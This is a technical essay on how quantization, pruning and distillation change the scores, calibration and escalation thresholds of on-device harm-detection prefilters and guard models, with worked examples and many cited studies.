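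On the messaging service, harm is much rarer and misses cost much more. If the benchmark's error rates applied there, all six general-purpose models would cost more at their default decisions than escalating nothing. OLMo would have the lowest cost, at about 216,000 units a day compared with 200,000 for escalating nothing, and it would escalate 98,000 messages, almost five times the server's capacity. Accuracy and miss rates at the default threshold are therefore of little use for judging a prefilter. The operator needs to know how many harmful messages the model catches when it flags no more than about 2% of harmless ones.

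*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 guard models and counts their overconfident errors, meaning wrong answers with more than 90% confidence. The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, made few such errors and had the lowest average ECE, 0.088. The Qwen3Guard models ranked items very well but had higher ECE and made more overconfident errors.

The same study shows that ECE can miss large differences between models. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost equal average ECE, 0.127 and 0.126, but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4 did worse than a model that gave every item a score of 0.5, which would have a log loss of 0.69. This points to some extremely confident mistakes. For a prefilter, the dangerous mistakes are harmful items with scores near zero, so a report should count those separately from harmless items with scores near one.

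### Scores pinned at zero or one

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects detection when false alarms must be rare. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to detect unsafe text and ran it with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe items at the default threshold but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of safe items, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same limit, even though its overall accuracy was lower than with reasoning.

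Reasoning pushed scores towards the extremes, including scores for wrong answers. In one example, a different Llama model first gave a safe text a 9% probability of being unsafe, but by the end of its reasoning gave it 99%. A threshold can't separate such a mistake from a correct detection with the same score.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Na's ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that scores items without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%. A 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless items, the reasoning guard's recall (the share of harmful items it caught) fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

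Tied scores explain a loss of that size. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 80% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. No threshold can separate these items, so the operator can meet a 1% limit on false alarms only by flagging a random tenth of them, which catches 8% of the harmful items. Similarly, a harmful message with a score of 0 stays on the phone unless the operator escalates everything. A compressed model with 8-bit outputs can produce similar ties.

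ECE doesn't expose this fault. If a guard gives only zeros and ones, its ECE equals its error rate, so a guard that is right 96% of the time has an ECE of 4%, slightly better than ResponseGuard's. Counting the distinct scores is a quick way to find the problem.

Na compared ResponseGuard with a single reasoning guard that had a different base model and training objective, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Chegini and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence about that effect. Despite its low ECE, ResponseGuard interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies when it checked them after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5.

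### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who reads that an on-device model "is calibrated" should ask for the following before accepting the claim:

- the exact model file, software, device type and any prompt behind the scores
- the source of the test items, the share that is harmful, and any earlier use of them in training or correction
- a reliability diagram of harm scores, with the number of items and of harmful items in each bin
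- the predicted and actual number of harmful items in the band around each threshold, with a confidence interval
- the number of distinct scores, and the share of items at the lowest and highest
- the miss rate and escalation rate at the proposed threshold, separately for each language and type of message.

Measuring the escalation rate requires a large sample of ordinary traffic. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that should flag 1% of legitimate messages and send 500 a day to analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750. A test with 1,000 legitimate emails would produce about 10 false alarms at the 1% rate and 15 at 1.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

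The reviewer should also ask for results on messages of a different kind from those used to set the threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that flags text by its similarity to known examples. Its thresholds produced no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. With new request templates and source formats, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies (8%) from one model and 69 (36%) from the other. Chance can't explain the change, because a true rate above about 1.6% would rarely produce no alerts in 192 replies.

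## What quantization does to scores

Quantization rounds a model's numbers, which gives every item's logit a small error. Part of the error differs from item to item and reorders items near the threshold. The rest moves all logits in a common pattern and can add thousands of escalations a day without changing accuracy at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

### From rounded numbers to an error in the logit

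Quantization software usually divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale factor. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, used groups of 64 weights in two small language models from the Qwen3 family. For b-bit weights, their scale factor was

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1),

where max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of s moves it by at most s/2.

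Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.635. At 8 bits, the step size s is 0.635/127 = 0.005, and a weight of 0.123 becomes 25 × 0.005 = 0.125. At 4 bits, s is 0.635/7, or about 0.091, so the same weight becomes 0.091, and any weight smaller than about 0.045 becomes zero. In the smaller Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), rounding set 0.9% of the weights to zero at 8 bits and 15.8% at 4 bits. One unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for its whole group, so software keeps the groups small.

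Many phones also quantize activations, the intermediate values that a network computes for each input. Their range varies with the input, so the software sets a fixed range in advance by running the model on sample inputs, and later clips any value outside that range to the nearest limit. These samples are range-setting data, though many papers call them "calibration data". They have no labels, and using them doesn't make scores match observed frequencies.

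Each layer multiplies weights by activations, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer, so thousands of small rounding errors combine into a single error in the logit. For a given message and build, the phone gives the same score every time, but the error varies unpredictably across messages. *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (Xia, Ha and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats quantization as noise added to the original network's values.

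### How often an item changes sides

Suppose the logit errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An item whose original logit is m away from the threshold then changes sides with probability

Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If σ is 0.25, an item 0.5 away from the threshold changes sides 2.3% of the time, and an item 0.1 away changes sides about 34% of the time.

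The messaging service's current threshold of 0.010 is a logit of about −4.6, and scores from 0.006 to 0.016 are within half a logit of it. On a typical day, 4,000 messages score between 0.0056 and 0.010, or about 6,800 per logit. If messages are equally dense just above the threshold, noise with σ = 0.25 logits moves about 670 messages across it in each direction. About 8 harmful messages drop below the threshold and 6 rise above it, so the miss rate increases from 10% to 10.2%.

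The damage is small because a message just below the threshold is almost as likely to be harmful as one just above it. But the damage grows roughly with the square of σ. With σ = 1, the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 14%.

A stricter rule doesn't rely on the normal distribution. Yang, Hou and colleagues show in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) that a model keeps its top answer if quantization changes every answer's score by less than half the gap between the top two. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) derives a similar condition for search results. In a prefilter, a message stays on the same side of the threshold if quantization changes its logit by less than the logit's distance from the threshold.

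Unfamiliar inputs can reduce these distances. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) compares an image classifier's results on clean and heavily corrupted images. Corruption reduced the gap between the original model's top two logits from 3.78 to 2.05 but left the quantization error about the same. As a result, the quantized model misclassified a larger share of the images that the original model classified correctly. That share rose by 2.7 percentage points with 8-bit weights and activations, and by 19.5 points with 3-bit ones.

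An estimate of σ from one build may not suit another, even at the same precision. Khan and colleagues tested this by replacing the rounding errors in the smaller Qwen3 model with random noise of the same size. At the noise level of 4-bit rounding, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 38.6% with one random draw and 33.4% with another. The draws also differed in how strongly the model preferred particular answer letters, regardless of the question. Making the four letters equally common would have required changing 15% of the answers in the first draw, 37% in the second, and 53% with actual 4-bit rounding.

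### When all the logits move together

A preference for one letter affects every item in the same direction. If a language model flags messages by answering "A", a stronger preference for "A" adds roughly the same amount to every harm logit. Quantization can also stretch or shrink the logits. Near the threshold, a simple model of all these effects is

new logit = a + b × old logit + noise,

where a is the shift and b the stretch.

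Suppose quantization shrinks every logit in the messaging service by 10%, so that b is 0.9. A message now reaches the threshold of −4.6 if its original logit was at least −5.1, which is a score of 0.006. The phones escalate about 23,500 messages a day to a server that can check 20,000. If b is 1.1, a message needs an original score of 0.015. Escalations fall to about 17,200, and the phones fail to escalate about 35 more harmful messages a day. Neither change moves any message across a score of 0.5, where the logit is zero, so an accuracy test at that cut-off would not detect either one.

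The operator can estimate the shift, stretch and noise without labels by running the original and compressed models on the same messages. Fitting a line to one model's logits against the other's near the threshold gives a and b, and the scatter about the line gives σ. Refitting a temperature after quantization can undo a stretch, but it can't undo the scatter, because the scatter changes the order of the messages by score.

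Yang and colleagues observed large shifts in a similar decision, in which language models judged whether a passage contained the answer to a question. They compared the models' decisions before and after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, which uses range-setting data to keep each layer's output close to the original. With Wikipedia text as that data, the share of questions judged answerable moved by an average of 22.7 percentage points over eight models. When three-quarters of the samples were ones the original model had been unsure about, the average shift was 10.0 points, and agreement with the original model's decisions rose from 74% to 85%.

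The same mixture was not the best choice for ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the models had no such borderline to preserve. A prefilter is more like the answerability task, which suggests including messages near the escalation threshold in the range-setting data, along with ordinary traffic. However, Yang and colleagues didn't test a threshold that low.

### Thresholds on 8-bit outputs

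Some software also returns the final probability as an 8-bit number. If its steps are 1/256, the possible scores run from 0 to 255/256, or about 0.996. Every message with an unrounded score above about 0.994 then gets the same top score, so reviewers can't use the score to decide which of those messages to read first.

Coarse steps also restrict the choice of escalation threshold. The lowest scores above zero are 0.0039, 0.0078 and 0.0117. With the threshold at 0.010, the phones escalate every message that rounds to 0.0117 or more, which includes any with an unrounded score of at least 0.0098. They escalate about 20,200 messages a day, slightly more than the server can check. The next higher threshold escalates only about 17,900. Some 970,000 messages tie at zero, so lowering the threshold to zero would escalate all of them at once.

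Setting the threshold on the logit avoids most of this. A higher logit always means a higher probability, so the messages stay in the same order, and the threshold of 0.010 becomes −4.595. Even an 8-bit logit, with 256 levels between −16 and 16, has steps of only 0.125. Near the threshold, one step changes the probability by about 13%, whereas the step from 0.0078 to 0.0117 in an 8-bit probability changes it by 50%. Reading the logit at higher precision is better still.

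Step sizes vary, so the operator should check them in the quantization specification of the runtime, the software that runs the model on the device.

### Early experiments

Xia and colleagues quantized image classifiers without retraining them, keeping activations at 8 bits and reducing the weights from 8 bits to 4. At first, mostly low-confidence predictions changed. Many of these had already been wrong, so accuracy fell much less than the number of changed predictions would suggest. More confident predictions began to change only as precision fell further.

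In a prefilter, though, quantization is most likely to change the decision for messages near the escalation threshold. A model that gives a message a 1% chance of being harmful is predicting "harmless" with 99% confidence. This experiment would count that prediction as unlikely to change, but with a threshold of 0.010, the message's score is as likely as not to cross the threshold.

In *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks* (2023), Kuang and Wong tested ShuffleNetV2, GhostNet-VGG and MobileOne, three networks suited to mobile devices, on everyday photographs and images of colorectal tissue. They quantized the networks to 8-bit weights and activations, to 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, and to 4 bits for both. Calibration worsened along with accuracy and was worst with 4-bit activations. GhostNet-VGG withstood quantization best. MobileOne was the best calibrated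 of the three on the photographs at full precision, but its quantized versions were very poorly calibrated, so good calibration before quantization doesn't guarantee good calibration in the build that users receive.

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) tested 4-bit GPTQ on models from four language-model families. Calibration error generally rose. LLaMA-7B's error on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a text, rose 4.1 percentage points from 37.8%. But the smallest OPT model's error on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell 3.5 points.

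They also found that confidence changed most where the original model had been unsure. Arithmetic may explain part of this pattern, since the same logit error changes a probability near 0.5 far more than one near the escalation threshold.

### Language models at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Khan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of precisions. They asked each of their two models 1,200 multiple-choice questions, with the answers in eight different orders, and simulated the rounding on a model with 16-bit weights. AUROC in the table is again the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

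| Model size | Bits per weight | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16 | 49.4% | 0.676 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| 0.6 billion | 8 | 48.7% | 0.670 | 0.183 | 0.683 |
| 0.6 billion | 4 | 35.1% | 0.683 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| 0.6 billion | 3 | 25.4% | 0.767 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| 1.7 billion | 16 | 67.4% | 0.914 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| 1.7 billion | 8 | 67.0% | 0.910 | 0.240 | 0.778 |
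| 1.7 billion | 4 | 61.8% | 0.902 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| 1.7 billion | 3 | 26.6% | 0.617 | 0.351 | 0.495 |

Khan and colleagues quantized two models using the simplest kind of rounding. At 8 bits, almost nothing changed. At 4 bits, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 14 points while its confidence stayed as high as before, and that confidence became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. At 3 bits, both models were close to guessing, and the smaller one was more confident than at any higher precision. Better quantization methods lose less at 3 and 4 bits.

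In the smaller model, 4-bit rounding also destabilized answers that the simple noise formula would treat as safe. On the questions where the 16-bit model had the widest margins, the 4-bit model chose different answers in 51% of comparisons between two orders of the options, compared with 17% for the larger model. In a very small prefilter at 4 bits, even harmful messages that scored far above the threshold before quantization may fall below it.

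Other studies report smaller and less regular effects. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested five language models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters at 8 and 4 bits. Calibration improved in some cases and worsened in others, and they judged the effect generally minor. But on a dataset of toxic comments, the task most like a prefilter's, 4-bit quantization reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 14% and its average confidence by 13%. When accuracy and confidence fall together, calibration error can stay almost the same even though the scores have changed substantially.

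Yang and colleagues tested eight language models at 4 bits on nine datasets. Depending on the quantization method, ECE was worse than at full precision in 58% to 67% of the 72 model-dataset pairs, and accuracy was worse in 76% to 85%.

Results are more consistent at 3 bits. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that ECE rose as the number of bits fell in two models that answer questions about images. At 4 bits, performance stayed within about 2 percentage points of the 16-bit model, but at 3 bits confidence became severely unstable.

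Recalibrating a threshold for each precision can control the error rate but not the share of inputs escalated. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes models that answer a question only if they are sufficiently certain. With a new threshold at 16, 8 and 4 bits, the error rate stayed below its 10% limit at every precision, but the share of questions answered was more sensitive to quantization. A prefilter recalibrated to a fixed limit on misses would likewise meet that limit, but its escalation rate would change. A threshold reused at another precision without recalibration does not guarantee that errors stay within the limit.

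Quantization may also affect some subjects more than others. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested 16-bit and Q5_K_M (roughly 5-bit) versions of Llama-3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions and measured how well the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers in four subjects.

| Subject | AUROC at 16 bits | AUROC in Q5_K_M |
|---|---|---|
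| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 |

The subjects kept the same order, but the gap between the best and the worst grew from 0.037 to 0.091. With only four subjects, chance would produce the same order one time in 24. Cacioli also computed the M-ratio, which compares this separation with how well the model performs on the questions. By that measure, the two orders had no correlation, and arts fell from first at 16 bits to last in Q5_K_M. The M-ratio is unstable when performance is weak, as it was in several subjects, so AUROC is the better guide here. For a prefilter, the growing gap is another reason to measure miss rates by group.

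### Why some quantized models stay calibrated

In *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression*, Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) obtained a result that seems to contradict most of these studies. They adapted 32-, 4-, 3- and 2-bit versions of two image classifiers, DeiT-T and Swin-T, to seven new datasets. ECE stayed level or decreased as precision fell.

Their networks had advantages over a model that is only rounded. The quantization method included distillation, so the networks could adapt to the rounding during training, and the 4-bit versions outperformed the originals on ImageNet. Misra and colleagues then adapted each quantized network by visual prompting, which trains a border of pixels to add to every image and matches the network's old classes to the new ones. Because the border was trained on the quantized network with labelled examples of the new task, it may have compensated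 for some of the remaining error. Kuang and Wong, by contrast, rounded networks after training and found that calibration got worse.

ECE can also stay level while a model becomes less useful. As accuracy fell with numerical precision, Misra and colleagues' networks became less confident in their correct answers and more uncertain in their wrong ones. A model with 80% accuracy and 85% confidence has the same 5-point gap as one with 60% accuracy and 65% confidence. In Khan and colleagues' smaller model, confidence held steady as accuracy fell, and ECE rose sharply.

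A general loss of confidence is a serious fault in a prefilter because it shrinks the logits towards zero, which raises the scores of many harmless messages above a threshold of 0.010. ECE could stay level or fall even while the phones overload the server with escalated messages. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of distillation, prompting and falling confidence, so it can't show that quantization by itself leaves calibration intact.

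Studies that report the same nominal precision may test different degrees of rounding. In *QuantiBias* (2026), Ferrara measured the bits per weight in published builds of two language models. A "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B averaged 5.2 bits because some parts kept higher precision, and two "2-bit" builds averaged 2.2 and 2.8. Software can also run the same stored weights with 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. Before applying a published result, an operator should therefore compare the measured bits per weight, the precision of the activations and the arithmetic, and any training after quantization.

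## What pruning and distillation do to scores

Pruning and distillation can change a model more drastically than rounding its weights. Either can leave the model unable to tell some harmful messages from harmless ones, so that both get the same scores and no later correction of the scores can separate them.

### How pruning can hide a kind of scam

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers. It is more useful on a phone, because a network full of scattered zeros needs special hardware or software to run faster.

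Suppose one neuron in the messaging service's classifier responds to fake rental offers. The phones receive 50 of these scams a day, and the neuron raises their logit from −7 to −3, a score of about 0.05. If pruning removes the neuron, the scams score 0.0009, the same as 50,000 harmless messages about flats. The phones no longer escalate any of the 50 scams, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 15%.

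Temperature scaling can't separate the scams from the harmless messages, and neither can any other function of the score. A reliability diagram wouldn't show the problem either, because about one in 1,000 messages in the merged group is harmful, which matches the score. To catch the scams, the phones would have to escalate all 50,000 harmless messages as well. Further training after pruning can teach other neurons to recognise the scams, but only if the training data contains enough of them.

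Misra and colleagues, whose quantized networks stayed well calibrated, found that pruned networks can lose the ability to make particular distinctions while keeping their overall accuracy. They tested versions of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, with 80% to 90% of the weights in each layer removed. The pruned versions matched the originals' accuracy on ImageNet, but after visual prompting for a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds, the gap in accuracy exceeded 50%.

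The same study included CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Structured pruning from 856 million to 280 million parameters cut its accuracy on the pet photographs from 92.8% to 49.1%. On satellite images of land use, accuracy fell only from almost 100% to 97.6%. Breeds often differ only in small details, which may be why accuracy fell so much more on the pet photographs. Many scams also differ from genuine messages only in small details.

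### Why pruning experiments disagree about calibration

Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, pruned networks by repeatedly removing 20% of the weights and retraining, until they found the version with the fewest test errors. The full networks were overconfident and the pruned ones underconfident. ECE rose after pruning, from 0.052 to 0.114 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and from 0.101 to 0.122 on small photographs (CIFAR-10).

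The training labels explain much of the underconfidence. Arora and colleagues deliberately shuffled some of them, 20% in their main experiments. With ten equally common classes, that makes about 18% of the labels wrong. A network that learns how often such labels are right will be underconfident on correctly labelled test images. The pruned networks were close to calibrated when the test labels contained the same noise. On artificial data with known probabilities, they were almost perfectly calibrated, but so were small networks that had never been pruned.

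Wrong labels could do more damage in a prefilter. If the training labels mark a random 1% of harmless messages as harmful, a model that learns those frequencies will give even plainly harmless messages a score of about 0.01, which is the phones' current threshold.

Misra and colleagues' pruned networks had the opposite fault. They adapted ResNet-50 networks, some with as few as 2% of their weights left, to eight datasets. With all three pruning methods they used, ECE was worse than the full network's on every dataset. As they removed more weights, the networks' confidence in wrong answers stayed level or rose. They adapted the networks with visual prompting, which does not adjust the remaining weights to the new task.

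Pruning improved calibration in a benchmark by Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*. They pruned image classifiers by 10% to 70% and then trained them further on the original task, CIFAR-10. With unstructured pruning, ECE was lower than the original network's at every pruning level. With two structured methods, ECE was similar or lower up to 40% or 50% pruning and didn't rise much after that.

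The pruned networks had 40 extra passes over the training data, which may account for some of the improvement. The pruning percentages also overstate how much the structured methods removed. For ResNet-110, 50% filter pruning removed half the filters in one layer of each block, and only in the first of the network's three stages.

Mitra and colleagues also tested the networks on images with added noise, blur or fog. Pruning did not worsen calibration on these images, but the heaviest corruption raised ECE as much as fivefold.

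Differences in training probably explain most of the disagreement between these studies. Mitra and colleagues retrained their pruned networks on the task with correct labels, Arora and colleagues retrained theirs on partly wrong labels, and Misra and colleagues left the weights unchanged. Arora and colleagues give a similar explanation for an earlier result by Hongru Yang and colleagues, who found that a pruned ResNet-50 was overconfident. An operator therefore can't predict from the pruning method alone whether scores will be too high or too low. None of these experiments included a class as rare as harm is in the messaging service, so they provide little evidence about scores near 0.01.

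### Whether rare kinds of harm lose most

The usual measures of importance put rare categories at a disadvantage. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) describes how Meta compressed a guard model to run on phones. Meta rated each neuron in the network's wide inner layers by its average squared activation over the training data, and removed the neurons with the lowest averages.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on the 0.1% of messages that resemble a rare scam and 0 on the rest. Its average squared activation is 0.1. A second neuron has an activation of 1 on every message, so its average is 1. Pruning by this measure removes the scam detector first, even though the second neuron may contribute nothing to the decision because its activation never varies.

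This bias is weaker if the data used to rate the neurons contains many examples of each kind of harm. Retraining can also repair some of the damage. The experiments above don't test rare kinds of harm directly, so it is uncertain how much pruning worsens their detection in practice.

An overall miss rate can hide such a loss. If a category makes up 1% of harmful messages, a sample of 200 contains only about two examples of it. A more efficient check is to run the original and pruned models on the same messages and have reviewers read the messages whose logits fell most. If many of them belong to one category, the operator can collect more examples of it and measure its miss rate separately.

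### The distillation loss and its temperature

The student usually learns from the labels as well as from the teacher's probabilities. Let t be the teacher's logit for a message, s the student's logit and y the label, which is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. With two classes, the usual loss for that message is

(1 − λ) × H(y, σ(s)) + λ × H(σ(t/T), σ(s/T)),

where σ turns a logit into a probability and

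H(a, b) = −[a ln b + (1 − a) ln(1 − b)].

The first term is the log loss on the label. The second is smallest when the student's probability equals the teacher's. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the teacher gets, and T is the distillation temperature.

A temperature (T) above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5 during training. If the teacher gives a message a score of 0.01 and T is 4, dividing the logit by 4 changes it from −4.6 to −1.15 and raises the probability to 0.24. With many classes, this gives the student more information about the answers to which the teacher gives low probabilities. The loss also divides the student's logit by 4, so a student that matches the teacher exactly has a logit of −4.6 before the division. Developers remove the temperature after training, so this student gives the message a score of 0.01.

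The distillation temperature is different from the one in temperature scaling, which is fitted to the finished model on labelled data and stays in the build. A student trained at T = 4 may still need temperature scaling, and the fitted value could be above or below 1.

### How a student becomes overconfident

A student with too few parameters can't copy every distinction its teacher makes. When it can't distinguish between the messages in a group, it minimizes the loss by assigning each message the average of the teacher's probabilities for that group. If the teacher is calibrated and the training messages resemble ordinary traffic, that average is also a calibrated score.

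A student trained on an unrealistic mix of messages learns the wrong average score. Suppose it can't tell parcel scams, which the teacher scores at 0.9, from genuine delivery notices, which the teacher scores at 0.001. If one in 1,000 of these messages is a scam, the average is 0.0019. If the training set contains equal numbers of both, the average is 0.45, and the phones will escalate every delivery notice.

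The teacher's overconfidence is another cause. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities, with weight 1 − k, and the bare label, with weight k. If the loss gives the teacher's output weight λ and the label weight 1 − λ, the label's total weight is 1 − λ + λk, which leaves λ(1 − k) for the calibrated probabilities. With λ at 0.9, raising k from 0 to 0.5 raises the label's total weight from 0.1 to 0.55, so the student learns mostly from labels. Each label assigns a probability of 1 to one answer, so training on labels keeps pushing the logits further from zero.

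Kim and colleagues divided the teacher's logits by an extra 1.5 before distillation, while still applying the ordinary distillation temperature to both models. The table shows two teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average confidences follow from the accuracies and calibration errors in the paper.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's confidence |
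|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | unchanged | 79.4% | 88.7% | 72.7% | 89.6% |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | softened | 79.4% | 78.8% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | unchanged | 75.6% | 86.8% | 75.3% | 86.5% |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | softened | 75.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 78.0% |

When the teacher's outputs were unchanged, each student was about as confident as its teacher. The WRN student was also about as accurate as its teacher, so both were overconfident by about 11 percentage points. The ShuffleNet student was nearly 7 points less accurate than its teacher, and it was overconfident by 17 points, compared with 9 for the teacher. If a student copies its teacher's confidence, it becomes more overconfident as it loses more accuracy in compression.

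Softening the teacher's outputs reduced the overconfident part of the students' ECE from 16.9 to 8.5 percentage points in the first pair and from 11.1 to 2.9 in the second. Both students also became slightly more accurate. In a separate comparison of 17 teachers, the teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's own accuracy did.

### Softening the teacher, and other remedies

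Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, used an earlier method that softens only the teacher's outputs, dividing the teacher's logits by the temperature but not the student's. The resulting students were much better calibrated than those trained with both sets of logits divided. They suggest that dividing the student's logits during training probably makes those logits grow, so the student becomes overconfident when the division stops. But their teachers and students had the same architecture, so these experiments didn't involve compression.

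In a two-class model, if only the teacher's logit t is softened with temperature T, a student that matches the softened outputs exactly has a logit of t/T, the same as temperature scaling would give the teacher. The student will be calibrated if the teacher's logits are too extreme by a factor of T, but underconfident if the teacher was already calibrated. Zhang and Sabuncu found that log loss got worse again when the temperature was too high.

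A prefilter is especially sensitive to the choice of temperature. With T at 1.5, a teacher score of 0.01 becomes a student score of about 0.045, and a student score of 0.01 corresponds to a teacher score of 0.001. If the service kept its threshold of 0.010, the phones would escalate more than 30,000 messages a day, far above the server's capacity. Kim and colleagues' setting of 1.5 suited overconfident classifiers with 100 classes. For a prefilter, the operator should choose the temperature by checking the teacher's scores near the escalation threshold and then set a new threshold for the student.

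In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) explain why accurate probabilities make good training targets. Two identical-looking messages can have different labels, which pull the student in different directions. With true probabilities, the same student output can fit both messages exactly. Under the paper's assumptions, a student trained on true probabilities settles at the best solution, while one trained on labels keeps fluctuating around it.

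Real teachers only estimate these probabilities. If their errors are random and average zero, the paper's formulas imply that, for a message with a small harm probability p, the teacher's estimate is less noisy than the label as long as the variance of its error is below about p. For p = 0.01, that allows a typical error of up to 0.1, ten times the probability itself. The student can average out such errors over many similar messages, but not consistent overconfidence, which the analysis doesn't cover.

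Morad and colleagues then tested Bayesian teachers, which treat their weights as uncertain and average the outputs of several randomly drawn networks. Such models tend to be better calibrated than ordinary ones. Across 12 teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, students of Bayesian teachers were always more accurate than students of ordinary teachers. The largest gain was 4.27 percentage points, from a Bayesian teacher only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one. A less computationally demanding method, which converts an existing network into a Bayesian one, also improved student accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairs, although it made the teachers slightly less accurate.

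Their main results cover accuracy and training stability, so they don't show directly that the students' scores are better calibrated. Teachers trained with squared error, which other researchers had proposed as a way to improve the teacher's probabilities, produced less accurate students than ordinary teachers in all six pairs with similar architectures.

A student can also learn to be less confident without retraining or converting its large teacher, which may be impractical. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, Krishna and Mishra, 2023) combines distillation with mixup, which blends two training images and trains the student to divide its probability between their labels in the same proportion. It also tests CutMix, which combines parts of two images. The teacher received only the original images. On CIFAR-100, the students were better calibrated than their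 teachers in all six pairs, and their ECE was up to five times lower than that of students trained without a teacher.

Mishra and colleagues found that ordinary distillation left the student poorly calibrated. Reducing the teacher's weight in the loss improved calibration but lowered accuracy, and adding blended images let them keep the accuracy. The method would need a text equivalent of blended images before it could help a message classifier.

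### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4

Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 combines pruning, quantization and distillation in a guard model small enough for a phone. Fedorov and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model that takes up about 2.8 GB on a device. They reduced it to about 440 MB in several steps:

- They removed four of its 16 layers, choosing ones that changed their input little, and cut the width of the inner layers from 8,192 neurons to 6,400.
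- They trained the model with simulated rounding, using 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, so that it could adapt to the errors. They also rounded its table of input words to 4 bits, without further training.
- They cut its output vocabulary from about 128,000 words and word pieces to the 20 that it needs, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the numbers of the harm categories.
- They distilled it from a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

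The vocabulary cut needn't affect the harm score. If the score compares only "safe" and "unsafe", its logit is the difference between the logits of those two words, and removing other words leaves that difference unchanged. But cutting layers and neurons changes how the model computes both logits.

The compressed model generates at least 30 tokens a second on an ordinary Android phone and takes at most 2.5 seconds to produce the first. In English, it performs about as well as the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B. Its F1 is 0.904, compared with 0.899, and its false-positive rate is 8.4%, compared with 9.0%.

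Results in other languages are less even. The table converts the false-positive rates into flags per 100,000 harmless messages. The paper gives F1 but no miss rates, so the miss rates here are estimates that assume half the test items in each language are harmful.

| Language | Harmless messages flagged, 1B | Harmless messages flagged, 1B-INT4 | Estimated miss rate, 1B | Estimated miss rate, 1B-INT4 |
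|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 8,400 | 11% | 11% |
| French | 1,200 | 7,200 | 10% | 17% |
| German | 6,000 | 13,500 | 21% | 17% |
| Italian | 11,100 | 11,100 | 10% | 10% |
| Spanish | 8,400 | 8,400 | 22% | 19% |
| Portuguese | 10,800 | 11,200 | 26% | 19% |
| Hindi | 8,800 | 10,400 | 25% | 29% |
| Vietnamese | 9,900 | 13,000 | 24% | 21% |
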